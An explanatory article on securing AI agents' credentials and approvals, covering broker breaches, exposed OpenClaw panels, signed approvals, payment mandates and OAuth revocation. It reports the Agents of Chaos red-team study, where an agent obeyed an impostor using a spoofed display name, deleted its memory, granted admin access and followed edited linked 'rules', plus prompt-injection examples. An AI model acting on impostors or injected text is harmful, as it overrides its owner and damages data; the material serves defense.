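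Some customers left Composio. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, ended its integrations while it looked for a safer way to restore the features. Hyperagent began building its own connections to common services and storing the credentials itself. This removes one company from the chain, but makes Hyperagent responsible for protecting the same kind of credential store.

### Composio's account of its new design

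Composio had started restricting access to tokens before the breach. In a changelog entry dated April 22, Composio (2026) said its programming interface would always hide tokens for connections made through its own OAuth applications. For customers who used their own applications, a project setting still determined whether tokens were hidden. Someone with a stolen project key might therefore have been able to retrieve tokens from projects that left them visible. Composio hasn't reported that the attacker did so, but after the breach it hid access tokens for every account.

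In September, O'Leary described further protections. Each tool call now runs in its own container, a separate environment that lasts only as long as the call. If this works as described, malicious code in one call can reach only the credential for that call. Composio stores only hashes of its own API keys, a precaution Moltbook had not taken. Staff need approval for privileged access, and the system logs that access.

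Customers can also keep the encryption keys themselves. They run a small program in their own cloud account, and only that program can decrypt their tokens. O'Leary says revoking the master key makes every credential "dead immediately". This is true of the encrypted copies, but a token someone has already stolen will work until it expires or the provider revokes it.

These are the company's own descriptions. O'Leary cites an audit of Composio's security controls and an outside penetration test, and reports that the company fixed every serious flaw the testers found. Such checks make the account more credible, but O'Leary doesn't explain what happened to the internal monitoring and repair tools the attacker entered through.

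Composio keeps the full contents of requests and responses for up to a year unless the customer turns this off, so its logs may contain a user's mail even when the tokens are safe. Deleting a connection also doesn't revoke the token at the provider unless the customer's software asks for that.

### Spread and concentrated risk

Whether a broker makes theft less likely depends on how well it protects its store and how well users would protect their own. To illustrate how the two arrangements differ with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people keep their agents' credentials on their own computers, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing them to a thief each year. Alternatively, all 10,000 use one broker that has a 1% chance each year of losing everything.

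| | Separate computers | One broker |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of loss in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of victims a year | 10,000 × 1% = 100 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 |
| Victims in a typical year | Between 80 and 120 | None |
| Chance of a year with no victims | Practically zero | 99% |
| Victims in a bad year | About 130 | 10,000 |

Sam, as one of the 10,000, has the same chance of loss either way. But the broker has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a breach, and could then lose everyone's credentials in one night.

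Losing everything at once has disadvantages that the average doesn't capture. Ten thousand people would need help on the same day, and a thief with access to many companies' code could use one company's code to attack another. But a broker can revoke thousands of tokens together, and it may notice the theft sooner than a person whose laptop has an infostealer, who may never find out.

#### What changes the broker's risk

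The average loss depends on both the chance of a breach and the share of credentials it exposes. A broker that limited every breach to a tenth of its users would average 10 victims a year instead of 100. Composio's breach exposed a known 0.3% of connections. At that share, one breach a year would affect an average of 30 people among 10,000 users with one connection each. Composio's actual share may have been higher, since the company could not rule out further exposure.

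Separate containers and project keys reduce the share of credentials that an attacker can reach. Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens limit what an attacker can do with each stolen credential, and a broker that can revoke tokens quickly shortens the time an attacker has to use them. Internal tools with broad privileges, caches of readable keys, and API keys that only the user can cancel increase the damage an attacker can do.

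A large store of credentials also attracts more skilled attackers than one laptop does. Shortly before the Composio breach, attackers reached Vercel with the help of tokens stolen from Context.ai, another AI company. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that in June an intruder used a stolen GitHub credential in an attack that affected the outside services connected to Klue, a business software company. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM thefts to a master key that nobody had revoked. These cases show that attackers target such companies, but not how often they succeed, because brokers that escape attack rarely make the news.

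The example also treats thefts from separate computers as independent, which isn't entirely true. A malicious skill like those in the ClawHavoc campaign can infect many computers in a day, so keeping credentials at home doesn't guarantee that losses will be spread out.

A broker also doesn't remove the risk at home. Sam's laptop still has browser cookies and a key to the broker. If the broker had a 1% risk and Sam's own 1% risk didn't fall, Sam's total chance of some loss would rise to almost 2%. A broker is worthwhile only if it protects Sam's accounts from enough local thefts to outweigh the new risk.

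Whether a broker would make the freelance programmer safer depends mostly on the current setup. If the agent runs under the programmer's own account with its tokens in plain files, a well-run broker would probably be safer. If the agent already has a separate account and narrow credentials, an outside broker adds less protection and gives the programmer another company to trust. A small broker on the same computer, running under an account that the agent can't read, avoids the large shared store of credentials, but the programmer has to maintain it.

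### Harmful calls that the rules allow

A broker cannot prevent a harmful call that its rules allow. If Sam's agent is allowed to send mail and follows an injected instruction to forward invoices to a stranger, the broker attaches the token and sends the email.

An attacker who controls the agent can also use the broker to reach accounts whose credentials the broker doesn't hold. If the agent is allowed to read the whole mailbox, the attacker can have it fetch password-reset emails for those accounts, even though the mailbox token never leaves the broker.

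Kenney and colleagues estimated how much a broker helps against different threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. With a broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only to 12, and the score for connections with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but their order is plausible because a broker mainly protects the credential itself.

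Some brokers also limit what each agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that gives each agent a short-lived token only that agent can use, and checks every call the agent makes. It blocked all four attacks in the researchers' test, including a stolen token and a compromised helper agent, while the ordinary setup allowed all of them. An attacker who completely takes over an agent can still do whatever that agent's token permits.

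The user can reduce the remaining risk by giving the broker stricter rules than the agent's token imposes. For example, the broker could allow mail only to a short list of addresses, if it can check the recipient. When a fixed rule isn't enough to judge an action, someone has to review the request before the broker sends it. Composio leaves that step to its customers, and O'Leary advises them to add it for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

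## Making sure that orders and approvals come from the user

Asking the user to approve a risky request helps only if the answer comes from the user. An agent takes orders through a chat account, an app or a control page. Anyone who gains access to one of these, or appears to be the user there, can direct the agent.

### Control panels on the open internet

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the user chats with the agent and changes its settings. It first shipped on January 5, 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. A panel is exposed if anyone on the internet can load it, even if using it requires a password or token.

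The panel normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, explains that users can change this during setup by choosing "LAN" as the place where OpenClaw listens for connections. This option covers every network the computer is on, which usually means the household for a laptop behind a home router, but the whole internet for a rented server with a public address. Cruz found that rented servers were the most common setup.

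A user who then opens the panel from elsewhere faces two checks. The first, for device identity, fails on an unencrypted connection because the browser blocks it, but the error message includes the name of a setting that turns the check off. The second is for a password or token, for which OpenClaw set no minimum length. Cruz got in with the letter "a".

Other users run a proxy on the same machine to pass requests from the internet to OpenClaw. Kaspersky explains that OpenClaw trusted local connections without a password, so behind a badly configured proxy it treated every stranger as a local user. In late January 2026, a researcher found nearly 1,000 installations that required no authentication. Another researcher, O'Reilly, who also found the Moltbook flaw, gained access to API keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history. O'Reilly could also send messages as the user and run commands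 with full administrator rights.

Attackers look for such panels too. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy panel who saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and sent commands directly to the gateway. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, included exposed control interfaces in its February investigation of OpenClaw.

#### Why the published counts differ

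Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from about 1,000 to 135,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early count, and Sabin (2026) reports Censys' latest in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the company's first 24 hours of scanning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact number. The largest count, also from SecurityScorecard, appears in CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

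| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Late January | Nearly 1,000 | Installations with no authentication |
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Web pages with the control panel's title |
| Cruz | January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 | Every distinct installation seen on any of those days |
| Infosecurity Magazine | February | 40,214 | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses |
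| CyberDesserts | February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's count at its peak |
| CyberDesserts | March 31 | 63,070 | Installations in Censys' data that had just answered a scan on one of four ports |
| Pogorelec | April 7 | 85,478 | Control panels found by Censys |
| Sabin | Published October 13 | More than 54,000 | Control panels found by Censys |

Timing explains part of the difference between the counts, since Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's total is cumulative, so it includes installations that ran for a day and disappeared. The unit also matters, since SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 installations per address and its figure would have been 29% lower if it had counted addresses. Kaspersky's number is small because it excludes panels that asked for a token, and most of the panels in Censys' January count asked for one.

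CyberDesserts compares February's 135,000 with March's 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. This is weak evidence because the two numbers come from different companies. Censys' own figures nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March. They then rose another 36% in one week, though this may be only because the April search covered more than four ports. The later drop to 54,000 is better evidence of a decline, if Censys counted the same way both times.

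None of these counts measures how many agents attackers took over. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine reports 63%, citing the same company's research. Sabin cautions that Censys' findings don't establish whether anyone could exploit the systems it found.

#### CVE-2026-25253

A panel that only the user can load may still leak its token. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw disclosed in early 2026, as a fault in the part of the panel's web address that specifies which gateway to use. If a user opened a malicious link, their browser could send the gateway token to an attacker.

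Keeping the panel off the internet did not prevent this, because the connection started from the user's side. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in late January. Updating the software doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so anyone who ran an older version should also replace the gateway token.

### An agent that believed a display name

An attacker can also give orders through an ordinary chat. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions.

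In one test, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent owned by Chris, for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Discord gives every account a permanent user ID, and Ash detected that the ID had not changed.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It judged the sender by the display name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the impostor's orders, it began to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. It also changed its name and gave the impostor administrator access.

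A researcher later used the same trick to report a false emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

This attack succeeded once, after other researchers had tried several times to impersonate the owner and failed, so the study gives no success rate for such attacks. In a separate test, an agent dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. Still, an attacker can keep trying, and a check that depends on the model's memory can stop working when someone opens a new chat.

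### Four ways to recognise the user

#### Check the account, not the name

The agent should take orders only from accounts whose IDs the user has listed in advance. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that it carries over from one channel to another. It is safer still if the software that receives messages checks the sender's ID against the list before the model sees any text. A stranger can't talk that software into making an exception, and messages from unlisted accounts never reach the model as orders.

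Such identifiers differ between services, and some channels have no good one. Anyone can write a false sender address on an email, for example. Mail providers catch many forgeries, but the user would be relying on every provider to do so. It is simpler not to accept orders by email.

An attacker who takes over the user's real chat account will pass the check because the ID is genuine. The freelance programmer should give orders from only one account, protect it with an authenticator app or a security key, and require a separate approval for anything costly.

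#### Pair each device

Pairing ties the control panel to particular phones and computers, each with its own private key. The user approves a new device once, from a machine the gateway already trusts. After that, the device signs a fresh challenge each time it connects, so an attacker can't connect with a stolen gateway token alone.

OpenClaw has this protection, but the setting that removes the browser error also turns pairing off for the control panel. Cruz calls the change "trivially easy", since it involves a single option. Pairing also fails if an attacker steals the device's private key along with the token, as in the infostealer case Hudson Rock reported.

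#### Keep the control panel private

Most users can set the panel to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, and give orders through chat. Those who need to reach the panel from elsewhere can use a virtual private network (VPN), which lets the user's phone connect to the gateway as if both were on the same private network. Cruz considers this the safest choice in OpenClaw's setup. OpenClaw's documentation also recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection to one machine that requires a login.

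To test this, the user can turn off Wi-Fi and the VPN on a phone, then try to open the panel at the computer's public address. If even the login page appears, the panel is exposed. A failed connection is a good sign, but CyberDesserts points out that closing a port doesn't limit what the agent can do. Someone who poses as the user in a chat can still give it orders.

#### Treat outside text as data

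A stranger can also impersonate the user in text that the agent reads. For example, an email that begins "Sam here, writing from my other address" may not be from Sam. Zhou and Zhang propose that outside information may inform a decision without granting authority. If Sam tells the agent to send a report to the accountant, the agent can look up the accountant's address in a trusted directory, but a request in the report to send a second copy elsewhere does not authorise the agent to send it.

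The agent's software can apply this rule only if it records where each piece of text came from. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (early 2026) found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. An instruction hidden in a forwarded "good morning" message could therefore influence the agent a week later, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

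Shapira and colleagues used this weakness to control an agent over time. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash had accepted the document once, and it followed the new rules too. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server.

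An agent should therefore save a copy of any rules the user has approved, not a link to a page that other people can change. Labelling text by origin lets the surrounding software require an approval whenever a stranger's text has led to an action, though the language model can still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Approval on a second channel

If an attacker controls the chat where the agent takes orders, asking for confirmation there achieves nothing. The agent has to send the request somewhere the attacker can't answer it, usually the user's phone.

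The OpenID Foundation published a standard way to do this in 2021, called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). "Backchannel" means that the agent's software contacts the provider directly instead of sending the user's browser there, so the user doesn't have to be at the same device. Suppose Sam's agent can only draft mail and now needs to send a contract to a client called Lee:

1. The agent's software asks the provider for permission to send. It identifies itself and Sam, lists the scope it wants, and adds a short message such as "Contract to Lee, 4821".
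2. The provider checks the software's credentials and returns a request number, an expiry time and the shortest interval at which it may ask for the result.
3. The provider contacts the phone that Sam registered earlier.
4. The phone shows the request and the message. Sam checks that the agent's chat shows the same number, then approves with a fingerprint or refuses.
5. Meanwhile, the agent's software asks for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds, and learns that the request is still pending. The standard also lets the provider notify the software when the answer arrives.
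6. If Sam approves, the provider issues an access token. If Sam refuses or the request expires, it returns an error.

Sweeney's delegation protocol uses a version of this flow whenever an agent asks for more than the user's existing rules allow. The server must keep a record of each approval, including the agent, the permissions and the expiry time, for at least 90 days. It must ask the user again if the agent wants broader permissions, if the grant has expired, if a different organisation starts running the agent, or if a security event prompts a review.

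The phone is a second channel only while the agent has no access to it. If an approval link is sent to a mailbox the agent reads, the agent can click it. The same problem arises if the user mirrors the phone's screen on a laptop the agent controls.

Basic CIBA also lets Sam permit more than the approval request shows. The message about Lee is only a label that the agent's software wrote. The token permits sending mail, so a hijacked agent could show "Contract to Lee" and then send the contract to someone else.

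### Binding the approval to one operation

SUDP, the design by Yu and colleagues described earlier, closes this gap by having the user sign the operation itself. The agent proposes a precise description, and a broker carries out that operation and no other. For Lee's contract, the description *o* might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Use Sam's mail credential to send one message |
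| Details | To lee@client.example, with a hash of the message and the attached contract |
| Who may carry it out | Sam's broker |
| Expiry | 15:10 today |
| Number of uses | 1 |

The broker also issues a random value *r* that works for one approval and expires within minutes. Sam's phone displays the operation, and Sam's security device signs the result of this calculation:

```text
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
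```

*H* is a hash function, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The label is fixed text that keeps the signature from counting as approval in some other setting. Before acting, the broker repeats the calculation with the description it received and checks Sam's signature against the result. If the agent changed the recipient after Sam approved, *H(o)* would be different and the check would fail. Replaying the old approval would fail too, because the broker accepts each *r* only once.

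Yu and colleagues require that the phone show everything *o* covers and that the action depend on nothing outside *o*. If the phone showed "send contract" but left out the address, Sam would be signing an address they had never seen. The phone and the broker must also encode the description the same way, or two different operations might produce the same bytes.

European banks already do something similar by tying the approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. Yu and colleagues consider this the closest precedent, but point out that it assumes the customer deals with the bank through a trusted app, with no agent in between.

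The expiry time and the number of uses matter because an approval can become outdated. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose recipient's contact details change after the user approves it. They also warn about retries. If the agent never learns whether its first attempt succeeded, trying again could send the contract or pay the bill twice. If the approval allowed only one use, the broker would refuse the second attempt, and Sam would have to find out what happened to the first.

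The cryptography adds less than a millisecond to each call in the researchers' software, so the main burden is on Sam's attention. Besides standing approvals for low-risk tasks, SUDP lets a user approve a list of operations with one signature, as long as the phone shows the whole list.

### A purchase with a signed mandate

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which applies a similar idea to purchases. The user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what an agent may buy. In that first version, an intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent will make later. A cart mandate covers one finished order, and the shop signs it before the user does to confirm the items and price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

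Suppose Sam wants a particular monitor but expects the price to fall during the week. Sam's intent mandate could look like this, with simplified field names and a delivery address and use limit added to make the example stricter:

```json
{
  "item": "Monitor, model M27",
  "merchants": ["shop-a.example", "shop-b.example"],
  "max_total": "300.00 USD",
  "deliver_to": "Sam's home address",
  "uses": 1,
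  "expires": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z"
}
```

1. On Monday, the agent drafts the mandate. Sam reads it on a phone and signs it with a key that stays on the phone.
2. On Wednesday night, Shop A lowers its price. The agent asks for an order, and the shop signs one for $289 including delivery.
3. The agent presents the order and Sam's mandate. Sam is asleep, so nobody signs this particular order.
4. The shop and the payment company check both signatures and compare the order with Sam's conditions.
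5. The bank learns that an agent made the purchase without the user present. It can approve the payment, refuse it or ask Sam to confirm.

If a thief copied the mandate on Tuesday, the result would depend on the mandate's conditions. The table covers the case where the shops and the payment company check all of them and the thief can also use the agent's payment method.

| What the thief tries | Result |
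|---|---|
| Buy gift cards | Fails, because the item is wrong |
| Raise the limit to $3,000 | Fails, because Sam's signature no longer matches |
| Buy the monitor for the thief's own address | Fails, because the mandate fixes the address |
| Sell Sam an empty box through a fake shop | Fails, because the mandate names two shops |
| Buy the monitor for Sam on Tuesday | Works, and Sam may pay up to $300 instead of $289 |
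| Order from both shops at the same moment | Works if the shops don't share a record of uses, and could cost Sam up to $600 |
| Buy anything after Friday's deadline | Fails |

The thief could do more if any of these conditions were missing. Without the list of shops, the fake shop could charge $300 for its empty box. Without the address, the thief could have the monitor delivered elsewhere. A thief with Sam's card number, by contrast, could try to buy anything at any shop until the bank noticed or the card reached its credit limit.

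The double order shows why someone has to record which mandates have been used, since a signature proves only what Sam allowed. A single broker or payment company can keep this record. Without it, two shops that check the same mandate separately can both find it valid. A mandate could also name the agent's public key, so that someone who stole the mandate would need the matching private key to use it.

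If Sam waits and signs the finished order, a thief can do even less with the stolen cart mandate. The thief could at most resubmit the same order, and the shop can refuse an order number it has already filled. But Sam would have to be awake when the price fell. Neither kind of mandate prevents the agent from making a poor choice within its limits. For example, a web page written to mislead the agent could steer it to Shop B's $299 offer when Shop A charges less.

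Standards for such mandates are still developing. Sweeney cites one Internet-Draft on intentions that a user authorises and an agent carries out later. Another proposes receipts that the user signs and records in a permanent log before the agent acts, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's operator to report what the user asked for.

### Users who approve without reading

All of these designs assume that the user reads the request, but research on older kinds of prompt suggests that many people don't. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app asked for during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

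Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect that the next one is dangerous.

In 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password triggered repeated login requests on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. An attacker who controlled an agent could similarly send its user repeated approval requests until the user accepted one.

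#### Better requests

The design of a prompt makes a large difference. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Firefox required more clicks and could remember exceptions, so its users may have seen fewer repeated warnings. The two browsers also had different users, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from design. Still, the results suggest that people don't ignore every warning.

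Changing a warning's appearance also helps. Anthony Vance and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps, some of which asked for alarming permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

Number matching makes it harder to approve a request without checking it, because the user has to type a number shown where the request began. A person who didn't start a login has no number to type. Microsoft made this compulsory for push approvals in its authenticator app in 2023. Number matching works less well against a hijacked agent, which can show the user the right number in its chat along with a plausible reason for the request. The user's best protection then is a phone screen that shows the actual recipient and amount.

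#### Fewer requests

The other approach is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running its coding agent in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Inside the sandbox, the agent could work freely on certain files and contact approved addresses, and had to ask only when it needed something else. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

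Zhou and Zhang's survey includes several systems with the same aim. Prudentia gives the agent the rules during planning so it can choose a method that needs fewer approvals. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and sends only the remaining actions to an assistant that can consult the user. Another design lets people choose allow, ask or deny based on an action's consequences, and reuses those answers. Predicting a user's answers from past choices would save more effort, but if the user had approved actions carelessly, the system would learn to do the same.

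The freelance programmer could sort the agent's actions in this way:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read clients' mail, write drafts, check free and busy times | Allow |
| Send a message to a regular client | Allow, up to ten a day |
| Send anything to a new address, or merge code into the main version | Ask on the phone, showing the recipient or the change |
| Buy something | Ask on the phone, or require a signed mandate |
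| Show a credential, add a new controlling account or device, or turn off approvals | Deny through the agent, so that only the programmer can do it in the settings |

The last row would have kept the false Chris from getting administrator access, provided that software outside the model enforced it. If dozens of approval requests still reach the phone each day, the programmer should move some routine actions to "allow" and narrow the credentials those actions use, because requests that nobody reads provide no protection.

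## Detecting misuse and revoking access

A thief who uses a stolen token on another computer never triggers the agent's approval prompts. The only trace may be in the logs of the service that accepted the token, where the thief's activity can look the same as the agent's or the user's.

### What logs show

Agents that work in the user's own signed-in browser leave the least useful logs, because the site receives only the user's session cookie. Token Security, which sells identity tools for AI agents, had this problem with an agent it built to operate its own product. The company explains in *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026) that it had the agent report when it was acting, which was possible only because it owned both the agent and the website. Google's Chrome labels its agent's page visits in the user's browsing history, which helps the user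 afterwards but not the website.

OAuth logs distinguish an agent's requests from the user's own. According to Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events*, an entry records that an application called a certain method "on behalf of" a user. If a thief steals the agent's token, the thief's requests also appear under the application's name, so the entry doesn't distinguish them from the agent's. A token that names the individual agent has the same weakness.

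Misuse may still differ from the user's normal activity in other details. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) recommends looking for unexpected request volumes, unfamiliar addresses, and access to services the user rarely uses.

| Signal | What could expose a thief | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | A token from a laptop in Leeds turns up in a data centre abroad | The thief works through the infected laptop, or the agent itself runs in a data centre |
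| Time | Requests arrive while the laptop is switched off | A hosted agent works all night |
| Volume | An agent that reads 50 messages a day fetches 20,000 | The thief wants only one password-reset email |
| Client identifier | An application appears that the user never approved | The thief uses the agent's own token |
| Type of request | An agent that sorts invoices searches the mailbox for "password" | The agent's tasks vary so much that nothing looks unusual |

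The time of a request is a strong signal of misuse for a local agent. The freelance programmer's mailbox token exists only on the laptop and in its backup, so if the laptop was off overnight, a request made with that token at 03:00 came from someone else. The programmer can also compare the provider's log with a record of the agent's own calls, kept where malware on the laptop can't change it. Any request that appears only in the provider's log needs an explanation.

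Neither check reveals a prompt injection. In the invoice example, the agent makes the request itself from its usual address, and the two logs match. The programmer would have to read the agent's transcript to find the injected instruction.

How much a user can see depends on the account. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log, available to administrators of organisations, that includes the client identifier, address, method and size of each response. The log records individual calls only in certain editions, mostly the more expensive ones. In the others, an administrator can see that someone granted an application access, but not what the application did with it. Google has added fields that show whether an AI agent performed an action and whether a user approved it. The approval field is either "True" or blank, so a blank doesn't establish that anyone refused.

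An ordinary Gmail user gets much less information. Google's *Last account activity* describes a page that shows the last 10 IP addresses that accessed the mailbox, including those of authorised applications, and the type of access. The page doesn't list the messages opened from each address.

### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product with agents that built documents, spreadsheets and presentations and could act in users' other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one employee of the hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access.

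In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment where it ran the product. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

The attacker used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Neither company has explained how the token led to control of the whole account.

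Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19, and Context.ai published its statement the same day. By April 23, Vercel had found a few more affected accounts, along with others that attackers seemed to have compromised separately. It declared the incident closed on October 16, 180 days after the disclosure. *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026) reports that Vercel has not said how many customers were affected and has found no evidence that the attacker read variables marked as sensitive.

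#### The first infection

Neither company's account explains how the intruder got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that in February, an infostealer called Lumma infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been searching for Roblox cheats. The malware stole Google Workspace credentials and logins for several developer services. Hudson Rock found no other infected Context.ai employee in its database and concluded it was "highly probable" that the intruder got in through this infection.

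The timing fits, and the stolen logins could have given an attacker access to the company's servers. But Hudson Rock sells access to its infection database, which includes only the infections Hudson Rock knows about. Wiz calls the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection as confirmed and cites among its sources Context.ai's statement, which doesn't mention malware. Hudson Rock also claims that revoking the employee's credentials promptly would have prevented the entire attack, which is true only if the attacker used them.

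#### A possible early warning

One Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had sent a leaked-key warning on April 10, nine days before the disclosure, about a key that existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, not as proof that Vercel already knew, but recommends that security teams give such warnings high priority. The advice suits individuals too, because a provider that finds a key in public may notice the theft before the key's owner does.

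#### What closing the servers left open

Context.ai shut down its servers after the attacker had already copied the tokens. The shutdown prevented further theft from the servers but did not disable the stolen tokens. Google checks whether a token is valid, not whether the application's servers are still running, so each grant would have remained active until someone revoked it.

It isn't clear whether cancelling every token in March would have kept the attacker out of Vercel. Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March, but Choda notes that nobody has published exact dates. Cancelling the tokens would at least have ended any access that still depended on the stolen one. The Vercel employee could also have removed the application, but had no particular reason to do so until someone reported the theft.

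Vercel and Context.ai each partly blamed the other, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. The evidence supports both complaints. Context.ai lost the token and didn't identify the loss for weeks, and Vercel let one employee's experiment open a path to its customers' secrets.

### Why deleting a connection is not revocation

Disconnecting an account in an agent's settings may leave the grant in place, as Hyperagent warned its users after the Composio breach. Closing the user's account with the agent's maker may also leave it in place. Google says that deleting an account with an outside application doesn't affect the user's Google Account, and that the user has to remove the application on Google's own page to revoke its access.

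#### The token revocation call

An application can cancel its tokens properly. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, define a request for this purpose. If Sam's mail agent supported it, the disconnect button would send something like this, with the application's own credentials in the third line:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.mail.example
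Authorization: Basic czZCaGRSa3F0MzpnWDFm...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=45ghiukldjahdnhzdauz&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The provider checks the application's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that application, and cancels the token. Providers that follow the standard must support cancellation for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. When an application cancels a refresh token, the provider should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. Cancelling the refresh token along with an access token is optional, so an agent that submits only its access token may leave a working refresh token behind.

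A success reply doesn't prove that the request cancelled anything. The provider sends the same reply for a token it doesn't recognise, because an invalid token needs no cancelling. An agent that submitted a damaged copy of a token would get a success reply while the real token kept working. If the provider is temporarily unavailable, it returns a different code, and the agent has to assume that the token still works and try again.

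The revocation call is meant for applications, so the user depends on the agent's maker to send it. The maker needs the token itself to do so. If a company erases its token store after a break-in without first revoking the tokens, it may lose the ability to cancel them this way while the thief still has copies.

#### Removing the application at the provider

The user can remove the application at the provider without the token. Google currently tells users to open the linked apps page, select "Access to your Google Account", choose the application, and then select "See details", "Remove access" and "Confirm".

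Two other links on the same page are easy to confuse with this one. "Sign in with Google" covers only how the user logs in to the other service, while a "Linked account" gives Google access to the user's account elsewhere. Deleting either of them doesn't take away an agent's permission to read mail. Removing any of the three also doesn't retrieve data, and Google warns that users may have to ask the application's maker to delete what it has already copied.

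#### Tokens that outlive the grant

An access token can keep working after the user removes the application. An opaque token fails at its next use, because the service has to ask the provider about it. A self-contained token, which the service checks by itself, works until it expires unless the provider has another way to tell the service that access was revoked.

If a thief renews a self-contained one-hour token at 09:02 and Sam removes the application at 09:03, the thief can keep reading mail until 10:02. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that short token lifetimes can limit this period, as can a direct message from the provider to the service, though no standard for such messages existed in 2013. They add that even an immediate cancellation may take time to reach all of a provider's servers.

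#### What a password change cancels

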